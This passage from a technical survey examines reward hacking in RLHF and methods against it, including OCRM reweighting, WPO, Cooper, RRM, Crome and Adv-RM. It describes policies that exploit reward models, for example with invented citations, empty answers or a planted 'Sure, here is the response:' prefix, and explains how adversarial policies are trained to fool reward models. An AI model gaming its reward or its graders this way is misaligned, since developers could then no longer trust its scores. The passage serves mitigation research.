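Raw weights for text go far beyond 135, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word pieces that a language model writes one at a time. If each token of a 50-token answer is five times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model, the weight is 5⁵⁰, or about 10³⁵, and its logarithm (the log-ratio) is about 80. Log-ratios of this size do occur. The average log-ratio of a policy's own answers is its KL divergence from the SFT model, and in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), one policy's gold score peaked at a KL divergence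 of about 100.

### A test in two dimensions

Ackermann and colleagues first tried OCRM on a task small enough to plot. There is one prompt, and an "answer" is a point *a* in a square that runs from −1.5 to 1.5 in each direction. The true reward is

$$r(a) = \big|\,\|a\| - 0.7\,\big| + \sin(4\pi a_1) + \sin(6\pi a_2)$$

The two sine waves make six ripples across the square in one direction and nine in the other. The reward model is a network with one hidden layer of four units, which has only 17 parameters and can't reproduce this surface. The starting policy draws points from a normal distribution around the middle of the square.

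As the policy moved, the reward model's gold agreement on pairs of the policy's own samples fell, and the true reward rose and then declined. Refitting the reward model with raw importance weights after 200,000 samples made it more accurate near the current policy, and training against it improved the policy further. Three rounds of refitting and training brought the policy close to the best possible reward, while ordinary PPO stagnated.

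The test setup suits the theory unusually well. The reward model is much too simple to represent the true reward. The starting policy covers the whole square, with even the corners having 1/25 of the density at the centre, so there were already some labelled points wherever the policy moved. An SFT model doesn't cover the space of possible texts this way, and its reward model has a billion or more parameters.

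### The algorithm for language models

In theory, the reward model needs a new fit after every policy update. That would be far too slow, so OCRM refits it only occasionally:

1. Train the first reward model on the labelled pairs with equal weights.
2. Train the policy against it with PPO for *k* updates. The experiments used 100,000 samples.
3. Compute the weight of every labelled pair from the current policy and the SFT model.
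4. Refit the reward model on all the labelled pairs with these weights.
5. Use the current policy as the new reference model for the KL penalty, so that the penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the refitted reward model should be accurate.
6. Reset PPO's value function, which estimates the reward to expect for a prompt, along with the optimizer's running averages. Then return to step 2.

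Ackermann and colleagues also tried refitting at intervals of 50,000, 25,000 and 10,000 samples, and found that longer intervals gave better final policies. They suspect that the value function is unreliable just after each reset. The refits take little time compared with PPO, which has to generate text. Each refit takes about 10 minutes to compute the weights and 42 minutes to train the reward model, so a run with three reward models took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, against 549 for ordinary PPO.

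### Results

The experiments used the same gold-reward setup as the re-implementation of RLP-SPG. The table gives win rates against the reference answers, where "two stages" means one refit and "three stages" means two refits.

| Task and policy | DPO | PPO | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 ± 0.7 | 62.9 ± 2.7 | 71.4 ± 2.9 | 73.6 ± 1.7 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
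| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Short chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Short chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The first row averages three seeds, and its gap of 10.7 points between PPO and three-stage OCRM is nearly six standard errors. The other rows are single runs. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B is due as much to a weak PPO baseline as to OCRM. PPO did much worse there than with the smaller Pythia model and lost to DPO. The team had reused the KL penalty from the 1B experiments. On the chatbot task the gains are only about 3 points, which a different seed could easily produce or erase. The 6.9B row replaces PPO with GRPO, a related algorithm that scores several answers to each prompt against their average.

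In another run with Pythia 1B, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model as both labeller and judge. PPO won 57.0% of comparisons, two-stage OCRM 62.9% and three-stage OCRM 70.4%. OCRM still did better than PPO when there were fewer labelled pairs, though DPO did better than either when labels were scarce.

### How much the weights matter

Since raw weights vary so wildly, Ackermann and colleagues flatten them by raising them to a power *η* between 0 and 1. At *η* = 1 the weights are unchanged, and at *η* = 0 every pair counts the same. Flattening makes the estimate less noisy but brings back some of the bias that weighting was meant to remove. All the main language-model experiments used *η* = 0.001. A pair with a log-ratio of 80, whose raw weight is e⁸⁰, then has a weight of

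$$\left(e^{80}\right)^{0.001} = e^{0.08} \approx 1.08$$

The team also replaced the raw ratio *ρ* with a relative weight, *ρ*/(0.9 + 0.1*ρ*), which flattened the weights further at the upper end because it can never exceed 10. Raised to the power 0.001, it is at most about 1.002. A pair with a log-ratio of −80 has a weight of about 0.92. The refitted reward model therefore trained on nearly the same mixture of pairs as the first one.

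Ackermann and colleagues explain their choice of *η* = 0.001 by saying that chatbot answers have 106 tokens, so this exponent approximates the geometric mean of the per-token ratios. But the exponent for that mean is 1/106, or about 0.009, nine times as large. The researchers also tested other exponents on summaries, with two stages and one run each. The middle column shows what each setting does to a pair with a log-ratio of 80.

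| Setting | Weight at a log-ratio of 80 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | | 64.4 |
| η = 0.001, relative weights | 1.002 | 74.4 |
| η = 0.001 | 1.08 | 74.3 |
| η = 0.003 | 1.27 | 70.0 |
| η = 0.01 | 2.2 | 74.3 |
| η = 0.03 | 11 | 72.2 |

Every setting beat PPO, but the win rate doesn't rise or fall with the strength of the weights, and the differences between exponents are about as large as those expected between seeds. The sweep has no run with equal weights (*η* = 0). If such a run also scored about 74%, the reweighting would have contributed nothing.

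In the ablation, much of the gain seems to come from moving the KL reference to the latest policy rather than from reweighting. In a single-seed comparison on summaries, PPO scored 59.6%, and resetting the value function and optimizer raised it only to 60.0%. Moving the reference while keeping the first reward model gave 67.5%. Full OCRM scored 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The moved reference therefore accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points between PPO and three-stage OCRM, and the remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the variation between seeds. Longer runs reached 74.4% with four stages and 74.9% with five.

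The mathematics of the KL penalty shows why moving the reference has such an effect. If each stage trains until the policy is optimal, it multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by e^(r/β), so after *m* stages

$$\pi_{m+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r_1(x,y) + \dots + r_m(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where *r_i* is the reward model in stage *i*. If the reward model stays the same, three stages are equivalent to one run with a third of the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues checked whether a weaker penalty was the whole explanation by tuning β for ordinary PPO. This improved PPO's gold score, though not to OCRM's level. It also showed that the β of 0.05 in their main Pythia 1B comparison was not PPO's best, since 0.03 gave a higher gold score. They had not tuned β for OCRM either.

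If the reward models differ, the same formula describes a single run against their average, again with a weaker penalty. Three-stage OCRM could therefore work partly as a reward-model ensemble, since reward models trained on nearly the same data can still make different errors. Some gold-reward experiments found that ensembles reduce overoptimization, but in Ono and colleagues' test on summaries, an ensemble of three ended at a win rate of 6.1%, compared with 21.0% for a single reward model.

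Stronger weights might not have helped much either. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence a deep network early in training, but that their influence fades over successive passes through the data if the network can classify all of it correctly. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained this formally. The finding weakens the misspecification argument, which assumes the reward model can't fit every pair. A reward model with billions of parameters may be able to, and then it doesn't have to trade accuracy on old answers for accuracy on new ones, whatever the weights. Stopping training early limits the problem, and Byrd and Lipton found that some kinds of regularization partly restore the weights' influence.

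### What happened to gold agreement

Ackermann and colleagues measured gold agreement on the policy's own answers only in the two-dimensional task. That measure shows directly whether the refit worked. For language models, they report win rates and gold scores, which also depend on the KL reference and the length of training.

Ono and colleagues, a team that includes all three OCRM researchers, later measured a frozen reward model's gold agreement on pairs of the policy's answers, using Pythia 1B. Agreement fell toward 50% as the policy moved away from the SFT model, and it averaged 53% over the whole run. They don't report the same measurement for OCRM, so nobody has shown how much of the lost agreement reweighting recovers.

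In a single run by Ono and colleagues, using a variant of GRPO and about 116,000 labelled pairs, the final policy's win rate on summaries was 21.0% without OCRM and 57.6% with it. The policy without OCRM had peaked at 55.8% before it collapsed. OCRM prevented the collapse and ended about 2 points above that peak. The description of OCRM in this experiment is puzzling, because Ono and colleagues write that it retrains the reward model on the policy's own answers, while the published algorithm uses only the old answers.

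The paper's own method, SignCert-PO, leaves the reward model alone and changes the policy update. It gives less weight to an answer if a small change in the reward model's last layer would reverse whether the update makes that answer more or less likely. It reached 60.0% alone and 62.3% with OCRM. The small difference again suggests that both methods mainly stop the policy from going too far.

### Weighted Preference Optimization

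OCRM needs the probability that the original model gave to every labelled answer. This is available when the developer's own SFT model wrote them, but public preference datasets often mix answers from many models. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), which Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, developed at Zoom, avoids the problem by leaving that probability out. It applies to DPO, which has no separate reward model, and multiplies the loss on each pair by a weight for each answer. For an answer of *T* tokens the basic weight is

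$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the current policy gives to its tokens. The default version also divides each token's probability by the value expected for a token drawn from the policy, so that the policy's own answers weigh about 1 even where it is unsure what to write.

Leaving out the original model's probabilities changes which answers count most. Suppose one answer has a probability of 20% under both the original model and the current policy, while another has gone from 0.1% to 2%. The importance weights are 1 and 20, so the answer that the policy has become more likely to write counts more. The current policy's probabilities alone give weights of 0.2 and 0.02, so the first answer counts ten times as much as the second. Ackermann and colleagues point out that WPO's weights would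 be correct only if the original model had written every answer with equal probability.

WPO still improved on DPO in the original experiments. On 63,000 pairs written by other models, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 20.6% to 24.4% for Mistral 7B and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama 3 8B, averaged over five seeds. In Ackermann and colleagues' comparison, WPO beat DPO in three of the six settings and lost in the other three, although they describe the improvement as consistent. They used the basic weight, the only one implemented in WPO's public code.

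Zhou and colleagues also found that weighting by the rejected answer alone worked about as well as the full method, while weighting by the preferred answer alone did worse than unweighted DPO in most settings. They conclude that the rejected answers in particular should resemble what the policy currently writes. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) later applied importance ratios to DPO-style training and included a way to control their variance.

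### Answers that the labelled data lacks

In the earlier example of a policy that invents studies, suppose the SFT model did so in one answer in 10,000 and the current policy does so in 70%. About 56 of the 278,496 labelled pairs contain exactly one answer with an invented study. If the weights depended only on whether an answer contains an invented study, each of those 56 pairs would have a raw weight of 2,100, compared with 0.09 for a pair with no invented study. The 56 pairs would have 82% of the total weight, so a few wrong labels among them could decide the outcome of the refit. With the flattened weights from the experiments, they would have 0.02% of the total, the same as before weighting.

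Real weights are also less precise than this, because they depend on every token of an answer. A labelled answer that cites an invented study would get a low weight if the rest of its wording no longer resembled the policy's.

If none of the SFT model's labelled answers contains an invented study, there is no pair to weight. Ackermann and colleagues note that the ratio is well defined because a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero. But a text with a positive probability may still never appear in a dataset. If half of the policy's answers have a log-ratio of 80 or more, the SFT model writes such an answer with a probability of at most 0.5 × e⁻⁸⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁵, and the labelled data contain only about 557,000 answers.

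The reward model can still score such an answer sensibly if the answer shares the relevant features with labelled ones. For example, a summary with new wording can leave out the main point just as an old one did. The reward model has to extrapolate when the behaviour is new, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists styles, lengths, formats and loopholes that were rare in the labelled data as cases where this happens. An exploit that appears in none of the labelled pairs adds nothing to the weighted loss, whatever the exponent.

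## Building preference pairs by corrupting or editing answers

When the labelled pairs contain no examples of an exploit, a developer can write new pairs in which the better answer is known from how the pair was made. For example, if someone puts a mistake into a correct solution, the original is better, so nobody has to compare the two.

Cooper (August 2025) builds these pairs during reinforcement learning, using solutions the current policy has just written. It prevented a collapse that occurred with a fixed reward model, but it needs problems with known answers because it relies on those answers to judge quality. Other methods edit or recombine the answers in a fixed preference dataset, mostly to make the reward model ignore length, formatting and similar features. These methods also make reward models somewhat more accurate on distortions absent from their training data, but much of the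 accuracy loss from those distortions remains.

### Cooper's training step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains policies on mathematics problems that come with reference answers. Its reward model, VerifyRM, reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's solution, and returns a score between 0 and 1. VerifyRM was trained without human comparisons. To make its training data, the team had eleven language models solve problems from seven datasets. Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference by fixed rules, and Qwen3-4B, a language model, then graded the solutions. Of about 65,000 solutions, the team kept the 58,700 on which the two graders agreed.

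Each step of reinforcement learning then updates both models:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each question in the batch.
2. VerifyRM scores them, and GRPO updates the policy on those scores.
3. Math-Verify checks the 16 solutions, and Cooper picks one at random from those that pass. This is the preferred answer.
4. An assistant language model rewrites that solution so that it reaches a wrong result. If Math-Verify still accepts the rewrite, the assistant tries again. The rejected answer is the first rewrite that fails the check.
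5. VerifyRM trains on the pair.

With *q* for the question and *a* for the reference answer, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with one more input:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(q,a,y^+) - r(q,a,y^-)\big)$$

Suppose the question is 12 × 15 and the policy writes 120 + 60 = 180. The assistant changes this to 120 + 50 = 170, which Math-Verify rejects. If the reward model gives the two answers raw scores of 2.0 and 1.5, their rewards after the sigmoid are 0.88 and 0.82, so the correct answer's reward is only 0.06 higher. The loss is 0.47, and training on the pair widens the gap.

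Cooper leaves a question out of the reward model's loss for that step if it can't build a valid pair, which happens whenever none of the 16 solutions passes the check. Math-Verify recognises only 63% of correct solutions, so if the policy solves a question 20% of the time, about 12% of attempts to build a pair fail this way. If it solves the question 2% of the time, about 82% fail. The reward model therefore gets the fewest corrections on questions the policy almost always gets wrong, including any where the policy has learned to write an exploit instead of a solution.

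In a test on VerifyBench, a set of graded solutions, Math-Verify accepted 63% of the correct solutions. It accepted 360 solutions in total, of which 345 were right, and rejected 738, of which 204 were right. So 96% of its acceptances were correct, but 28% of its rejections were wrong, mostly because the program can't parse unusual formats. This is presumably why Cooper doesn't use the policy's own rejected solutions as bad examples.

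The same weakness affects step 4. Hong and colleagues justify using the program to check the rewrite by citing its high precision, but precision measures how often its acceptances are right, and this step relies on its rejections. A correct rewrite in a format the program can't read would count as wrong. The risk is smaller than 28%, since the assistant starts from a solution the program could read and is told to make it wrong.

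### A fixed reward model and an updated one

The experiments used two small policies, 10,000 training problems and ten passes through the data. The assistant was a copy of the starting policy, so it added no outside knowledge. Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with a fixed VerifyRM and with Math-Verify used directly as the reward. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

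| Reward | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Fixed VerifyRM | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Math-Verify | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

(For Qwen, the paper prints averages of 54.9 for the starting model and 38.9 for the fixed reward model, but its own columns average 54.6 and 29.2.)

Training against the fixed reward model, VerifyRM, left both policies much worse than when they started. Qwen's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark collapsed around step 120, just as its training reward rose to nearly 1.0. The policy had found solutions that VerifyRM scored high whether or not they were right. Under Cooper, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

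VerifyRM's accuracy on VerifyBench didn't predict this. The reward model scored 89.4% before training, and the version that Cooper kept updating stayed at about 89.7%. Since the updates hardly changed accuracy on a fixed test set, they must have helped by improving accuracy on the policy's own answers, which Hong and colleagues didn't track.

The KL penalty also did little to keep the policy near its starting point when the reward model was fixed. Its weight was 0.001, and the published algorithm resets the reference to the current policy at every iteration. A stronger penalty might have delayed the collapse.

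Cooper beats Math-Verify by only half a point with both policies, or two or three problems on MATH500. A developer with reference answers and a checker can therefore get almost the same result with no reward model. Cooper's information about quality comes from the reference answers, and the assistant contributes only wrong solutions. Cooper would be more useful where a checker misses many good answers, since the reward model could then score the ones the checker can't parse. Open-ended requests have no reference answer, so step 3 can't begin. Hong and colleagues list this dependence on checking tools as a limitation.

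### Answers to other prompts

In *RRM* (robust reward model), a Google DeepMind paper from September 2024, Liu, Xiong and colleagues build preference pairs without a checker or an assistant. They assume that an answer to the question asked is better than an answer to some other question. Their method targets what they call context-free artifacts, features such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase that sway the reward model whatever the prompt.

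For each prompt in the preference data, the method draws two other prompts at random and borrows their answers. The prompt now has six answers, two of its own and four from elsewhere, which form 15 possible pairs:

- One pair has both of the prompt's own answers and keeps its human label.
- Eight pairs have one answer from each group, and the prompt's own answer wins, even if it is the one people rejected.
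- Six pairs have two borrowed answers, and the label is a tie.

This adds 14 pairs for every human-labeled pair, but many are too easy to teach the model anything. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the added pairs and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. On these pairs, the model either clearly favored one of two irrelevant answers or gave the relevant answer less than an 80% chance of being preferred. About 35% of the sampled pairs passed, which expanded the dataset from 700,000 human-labeled pairs to 2.4 million pairs in total.

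If the preferred answer is longer in 80% of human pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy on them by always choosing the longer answer. This works less well on the added pairs, where a long answer to the wrong question either ties with a short one or loses to an answer written for the prompt.

The team trained reward models with and without the added pairs, all based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and used each one to label the policy's own answers for DPO.

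| Measure | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 80.6 | 84.2 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 51.5 | 65.6 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| Policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 33.5 | 52.5 |
| Policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, raw | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 2,416 | 1,723 |

Most of the policy's gain comes from writing shorter answers that judges like about as much, since the raw win rate rose by only 2.2 points. ODIN, a method that targets only length by separating it from quality inside the reward model, gave even shorter answers, but its length-controlled win rate of 48.3% was slightly lower than RRM's. The ties contributed little. Without them, the length-controlled win rate was 51.7% and the overall MT-Bench score was slightly higher.

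Liu and colleagues also planted an exploit by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. They then trained an ordinary reward model and RRM on that data. When each model picked the best of 8 or 64 answers, some of which began with the phrase, RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did.

RRM trains its reward model only on fixed data. It borrows answers from the preference dataset, so it covers features that already vary there and don't depend on the prompt. It does much less about exploits specific to the question. For example, citing an invented study about vitamin C makes an answer to a question about vitamin C look more relevant, and comparison with a borrowed answer about bicycle repair can't teach the reward model to discount the citation. The rule that a relevant answer always beats a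 borrowed one can also be wrong, for instance when the relevant answer is harmful and people rejected it.

### Edits that change one attribute

*RLCD* (2023) describes an earlier method that creates pairs by changing the prompt. It adds an instruction that encourages, say, harmlessness to one copy of the prompt and an instruction that discourages it to another. The starting language model, not a policy in training, answers both, and the answer to the encouraging prompt counts as preferred without any further check. This needs no stronger model, but the label is wrong whenever the model ignores the instruction. The two answers can also differ in many other ways. Edited pairs can be more precise because the two answers share most of their text.

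Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, edit existing answers to target five habits: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. In one example, they expand a sentence on the benefits of exercise for the heart, muscles and stress to about four times its length, adding asides on jogging and cortisol but making the same three points. In another, they put the benefits from a similar sentence in a numbered list. Across the models they tested, the wordier version won 60% of the time and the list 90%.

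One method for correcting a reward model takes human-labelled pairs in which neither answer has the unwanted habit, such as padding, and uses GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. The original preferred answer should still win. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, and padding adds 0.5 points. The gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.3 and the loss rises from 0.37 to 0.55, so training pushes harder to reduce the bonus for padding.

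Three annotators judged each of 100 test pairs per habit. After the correction, the reward models' disagreement with the majority fell by 23 points for vagueness, 17 for jargon and 3 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to overcorrection, since the reward models already favored lists about as often as people did and favored flattery less often than people did. Correcting with such edits assumes that the added feature never improves an answer, but people often prefer a list.

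*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that edits the quality of answers instead of their style. A language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) lists what makes an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or clarity. The model then rewrites a strong answer to be worse on one of these attributes, or a weak answer to be better, and changes as little else as possible. The better version is labeled as the preferred answer. For example, the model might rewrite an accurate answer about vitamin C and colds to claim that vitamin C prevents every cold, while keeping the same length and layout.

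Crome also places pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and labels them as ties, much as RRM does. This handles side effects of the rewriting. If making an answer clearer also makes it longer, the tie teaches the reward model that the length by itself is worth nothing. For a tie with score gap *Δ*, the loss is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

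which is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and reaches 1.13 at a gap of 2. (The paper prints this term with the opposite sign in the total loss, which would reward large gaps.) With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 that compares two answers directly, Crome averaged 87.8% on RewardBench, RRM 82.5% and ordinary training 81.2%. Most of the gain was in safety and reasoning.

Both methods edit answers from fixed datasets, and the editor can leave traces. In the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues add, GPT-4o rewrites only the rejected answer, so a reward model could lower its loss by giving lower scores to anything that reads like GPT-4o. The researchers mix in ordinary human-labelled pairs to limit such shifts. Crome uses rewrites as both preferred and rejected answers, which makes this shortcut less useful. In Cooper, the assistant writes every rejected answer, and the policy's style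 may drift away from the assistant's during training. VerifyRM's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed steady, which suggests that it didn't learn to rely on this difference in style.

### Exploits that no edit imitated

A simple model shows what an edited pair can teach. Let the score be a weighted sum of features, *r* = *w*·*f*(*y*), where the features might be accuracy, length and the presence of an invented study. Then the gradient of the loss is

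$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -(1-p)\,\big(f(y^+) - f(y^-)\big)$$

where *p* is the probability the reward model gives to the correct label. A feature's weight changes only if the feature differs between the two answers. Lengthening a rejected answer changes the weight on length, but if neither answer contains an invented study, the weight on invented studies stays where it was. Someone, or some model, has to put the exploit into the rejected answer first.

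A neural network's features overlap, so correcting one can affect others. Srivastava and colleagues tested this with reWordBench, which applies 23 changes that keep an answer's meaning, such as paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant text or code. Crome had not trained on any of these changes. A weaker open model, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, did the editing in this comparison.

| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench | Difference |
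|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6 | 60.0 | 20.6 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 64.7 | 17.9 |
| Crome | 85.2 | 67.9 | 17.3 |

Crome gained 7.9 points on the altered answers, but it also gained 4.5 points on the unaltered ones. The loss caused by the alterations shrank only from 20.6 points to 17.3, so Crome gives some protection against unfamiliar distortions, but most of the loss remains. RRM did nearly as well without an editing model.

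These distortions are also milder than those a policy in training would produce. Srivastava and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers. With 32 answers, Crome's picks beat RRM's by 45% to 22%, with the rest tied. Picking the best of *N* answers moves a policy by a KL divergence of at most log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is 2.5 for 32 answers, far below the 100 or so at which one of Ono and colleagues' policies peaked. A policy may still be able to exploit the reward model at divergences above 2.5.

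Another approach uses the reward model to guide the search for its own mistakes. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use a language model trained on preference pairs with the labels swapped, so that it writes bad answers. At each word, they consider its most likely next words and pick the one that the reward model scores highest, with a term that keeps the text fluent. This produces bad answers with high scores, and the reverse procedure produces good answers with low scores. They add a generated answer to the training data only if it reverses the reward model's ranking of the original pair.

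Pathmanathan and Huang's generated answers added 10% to the training data, while RRM multiplied it by eight. They then tested padding, capital letters, repetition and misspelling, none of which they had asked for in the generated answers. On average, their reward models lost less accuracy than RRM or ordinary ones, though they did slightly worse on capital letters. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell by 0.6 points on one dataset and 1.7 on the other, both within sampling error for 512 test pairs. They don't claim robustness in general, because no search of this kind can generate every failure. The generated answers also come from models trained on the fixed preference data, so the search covers what those models are likely to write, which may not be what a policy writes after thousands of training steps.

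*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a model to list features that seem to sway the reward model without affecting quality. A rewriting step then adds these features to rejected answers for further training. The list includes exploits that a developer wouldn't think of, but any exploit missing from it remains uncorrected.

Correcting the listed exploits can also push the policy toward others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a case in which correcting for length made the policy overconfident. Its factual accuracy fell in free-form answers but held steady on multiple-choice questions. Superficial features tend to correlate with one another and with quality, so when one stops raising the reward, the policy can shift to another.

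Some exploits look very different from edited answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checkers, includes a study in which policies trained against a yes-or-no judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems. Of the wrong answers that the judge accepted, 88% were empty. Pairs like Cooper's would probably never include an empty rejected answer, because an assistant told to turn a correct solution into a wrong one would still write out a solution.

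## Adv-RM: training a policy to find the reward model's mistakes

An edited pair corrects only an exploit that a person or model has imitated. Reinforcement learning finds exploits without a list, so a developer can train a separate policy just to find them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) does this with Adv-RM, a method developed at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech. Adv-RM trains an adversarial policy to write answers that one reward model scores high and another scores low, then adds those answers to the preference data as rejected answers.

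The adversary fooled every reward model the team attacked, including three of the strongest public ones. Retraining reward models on the adversary's answers let ordinary policy training run two to three times as long before quality fell, but raised peak quality only a little. The search misses any error that the two reward models share, and the team tested the retrained models only against the attack used to retrain them. A 2026 study of other attacks found that a defence against one attack often fails against another.

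### The adversary's reward

Call the reward model under attack *r₁* and the second one *r₂*. In the team's synthetic experiments, the two learned from the same preference pairs and differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data. Both use a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The adversarial policy starts from the SFT model, here Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and trains to maximize

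$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold *T(x)* is *r₁*'s average score for the SFT model's answers to prompt *x*. *C* is a constant meant to be large enough that an answer below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it.

A weight *λ* above 1 discourages the adversary from giving good answers that both models score high and one scores higher still. Such answers could meet the simpler goal of maximizing the disagreement between the two scores. Bukharin and colleagues tried weights of 8, 10 and 12.

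Take *λ* = 10, a threshold of 0 and a penalty of 25 points. A good answer that both models score at 1.0 earns 1 − 10 = −9. A bad answer that *r₁* scores at 0.4 and *r₂* at −2.0 earns 0.4 + 20 = 20.4. A bad answer that *r₁* recognizes, with a score of −1.5, earns −26.5. (The paper's appendix gives *C* as −25, but subtracting a negative number would reward the adversary for missing the threshold, so the sign is presumably a slip.)

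With this weight, lowering *r₂* by 0.1 counts as much as raising *r₁* by 1. In effect, the adversary is trained to find the answer that *r₂* scores lowest among those that *r₁* still scores above average.

### From adversarial answers to preference pairs

The team collects the answers that the adversary writes throughout its training and keeps those that pass two tests:

$$r_1(x,y) > T(x) \quad \text{and} \quad Z\big(U(x,y)\big) > 1.96, \qquad U = r_1 - \lambda\, r_2$$

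*Z* is the z-score, the number of standard deviations by which *U* exceeds its average on the SFT model's answers. If *U* is normally distributed over those answers, only one in 40 would pass the second test.

As a rough calculation, suppose the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.8 on SFT answers. With *λ* = 10, *U* then has a standard deviation of about 9.2, and the cutoff is 18.1. An answer that *r₁* scores at 0.4 passes if *r₂* scores it below −1.77, as it does for roughly 4% of the SFT model's answers. Whether an answer passes the filter therefore depends mostly on how low *r₂* scores it.

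Each surviving answer becomes the rejected half of a pair. The preferred half is an SFT answer to the same prompt, and *r₁* must score that answer above the SFT average so that the reward model doesn't learn to prefer poor SFT answers. The team adds about 1,000 such pairs to the original human comparisons, trains a new reward model from scratch with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and then trains a new adversary against it. They stop after two rounds because the attacks no longer work.

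Self-training would reinforce *r₁*'s high score for an adversarial answer. Adv-RM instead labels the answer as rejected in these pairs, so training on them lowers its score as much as a human label would, even when the label is wrong.

Bukharin and colleagues claim that *r₁* scores the adversarial answer above the SFT answer in every pair. Their published conditions don't guarantee this, since both answers only have to beat the same average. A pair whose SFT answer scores 0.6 and whose adversarial answer scores 0.3 would qualify, although the reward model already ranks it correctly and has little to learn from it.

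The filter also keeps Adv-RM from rejecting everything the policy writes, which would train the reward model to favor whatever resembles the SFT model. The team argues that unfamiliar answers are likely to be poor because they depart from the expert answers in the preference data. But an improving policy also writes unfamiliar answers, so Adv-RM relies on a low score from *r₂* to identify the poor ones.

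### When disagreement predicts quality

To check whether disagreement identifies bad answers, the team ran a gold-reward experiment like Gao and colleagues'. The gold reward was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a public reward model from NVIDIA, and the two smaller reward models had 8 billion parameters each. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was only −0.05 on ordinary samples from the SFT model, but −0.70 on adversarial samples. The average level of *r₁* was similar in both sets, so the target model's score can't explain the difference.

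Part of the contrast could be statistical, because disagreement varies little among ordinary samples, which weakens its correlation with other quantities. But if the slope and noise were the same in both sets, disagreement would have to vary about 20 times as much among the adversarial samples to explain the whole change.

The team uses one symbol for both the plain gap between the two scores and *r₁* − *λr₂*, so it isn't clear which they correlated. The plain gap seems likelier. With *λ* near 10, *r₁* − *λr₂* is mostly *r₂* with its sign reversed, so a correlation of −0.05 would mean that *r₂* barely tracked the quality of ordinary answers. On adversarial samples both quantities mostly follow *r₂*, which is far below *r₁* there. The −0.70 therefore suggests that a second reward model's scores do track how bad an answer is once the answer is bad enough.

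Bukharin and colleagues conclude that high disagreement is a good tool for finding adversarial answers, and that this justifies the cutoff of 1.96. They also conclude that penalizing disagreement throughout policy training, as some ensemble methods do, would add noise, because most of the penalized answers are ordinary. However, they measured only the two extremes, SFT samples and the output of an adversary trained to produce disagreement. A policy's answers halfway through an RLHF run are neither, so neither correlation shows how well disagreement works there.

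### How often the attacks succeeded

An attack succeeds if *r₁* ranks the adversarial answer above another answer while the gold reward ranks it below. The synthetic setting also had a stricter test, in which *r₁* had to score the answer above the SFT average while the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below that average.

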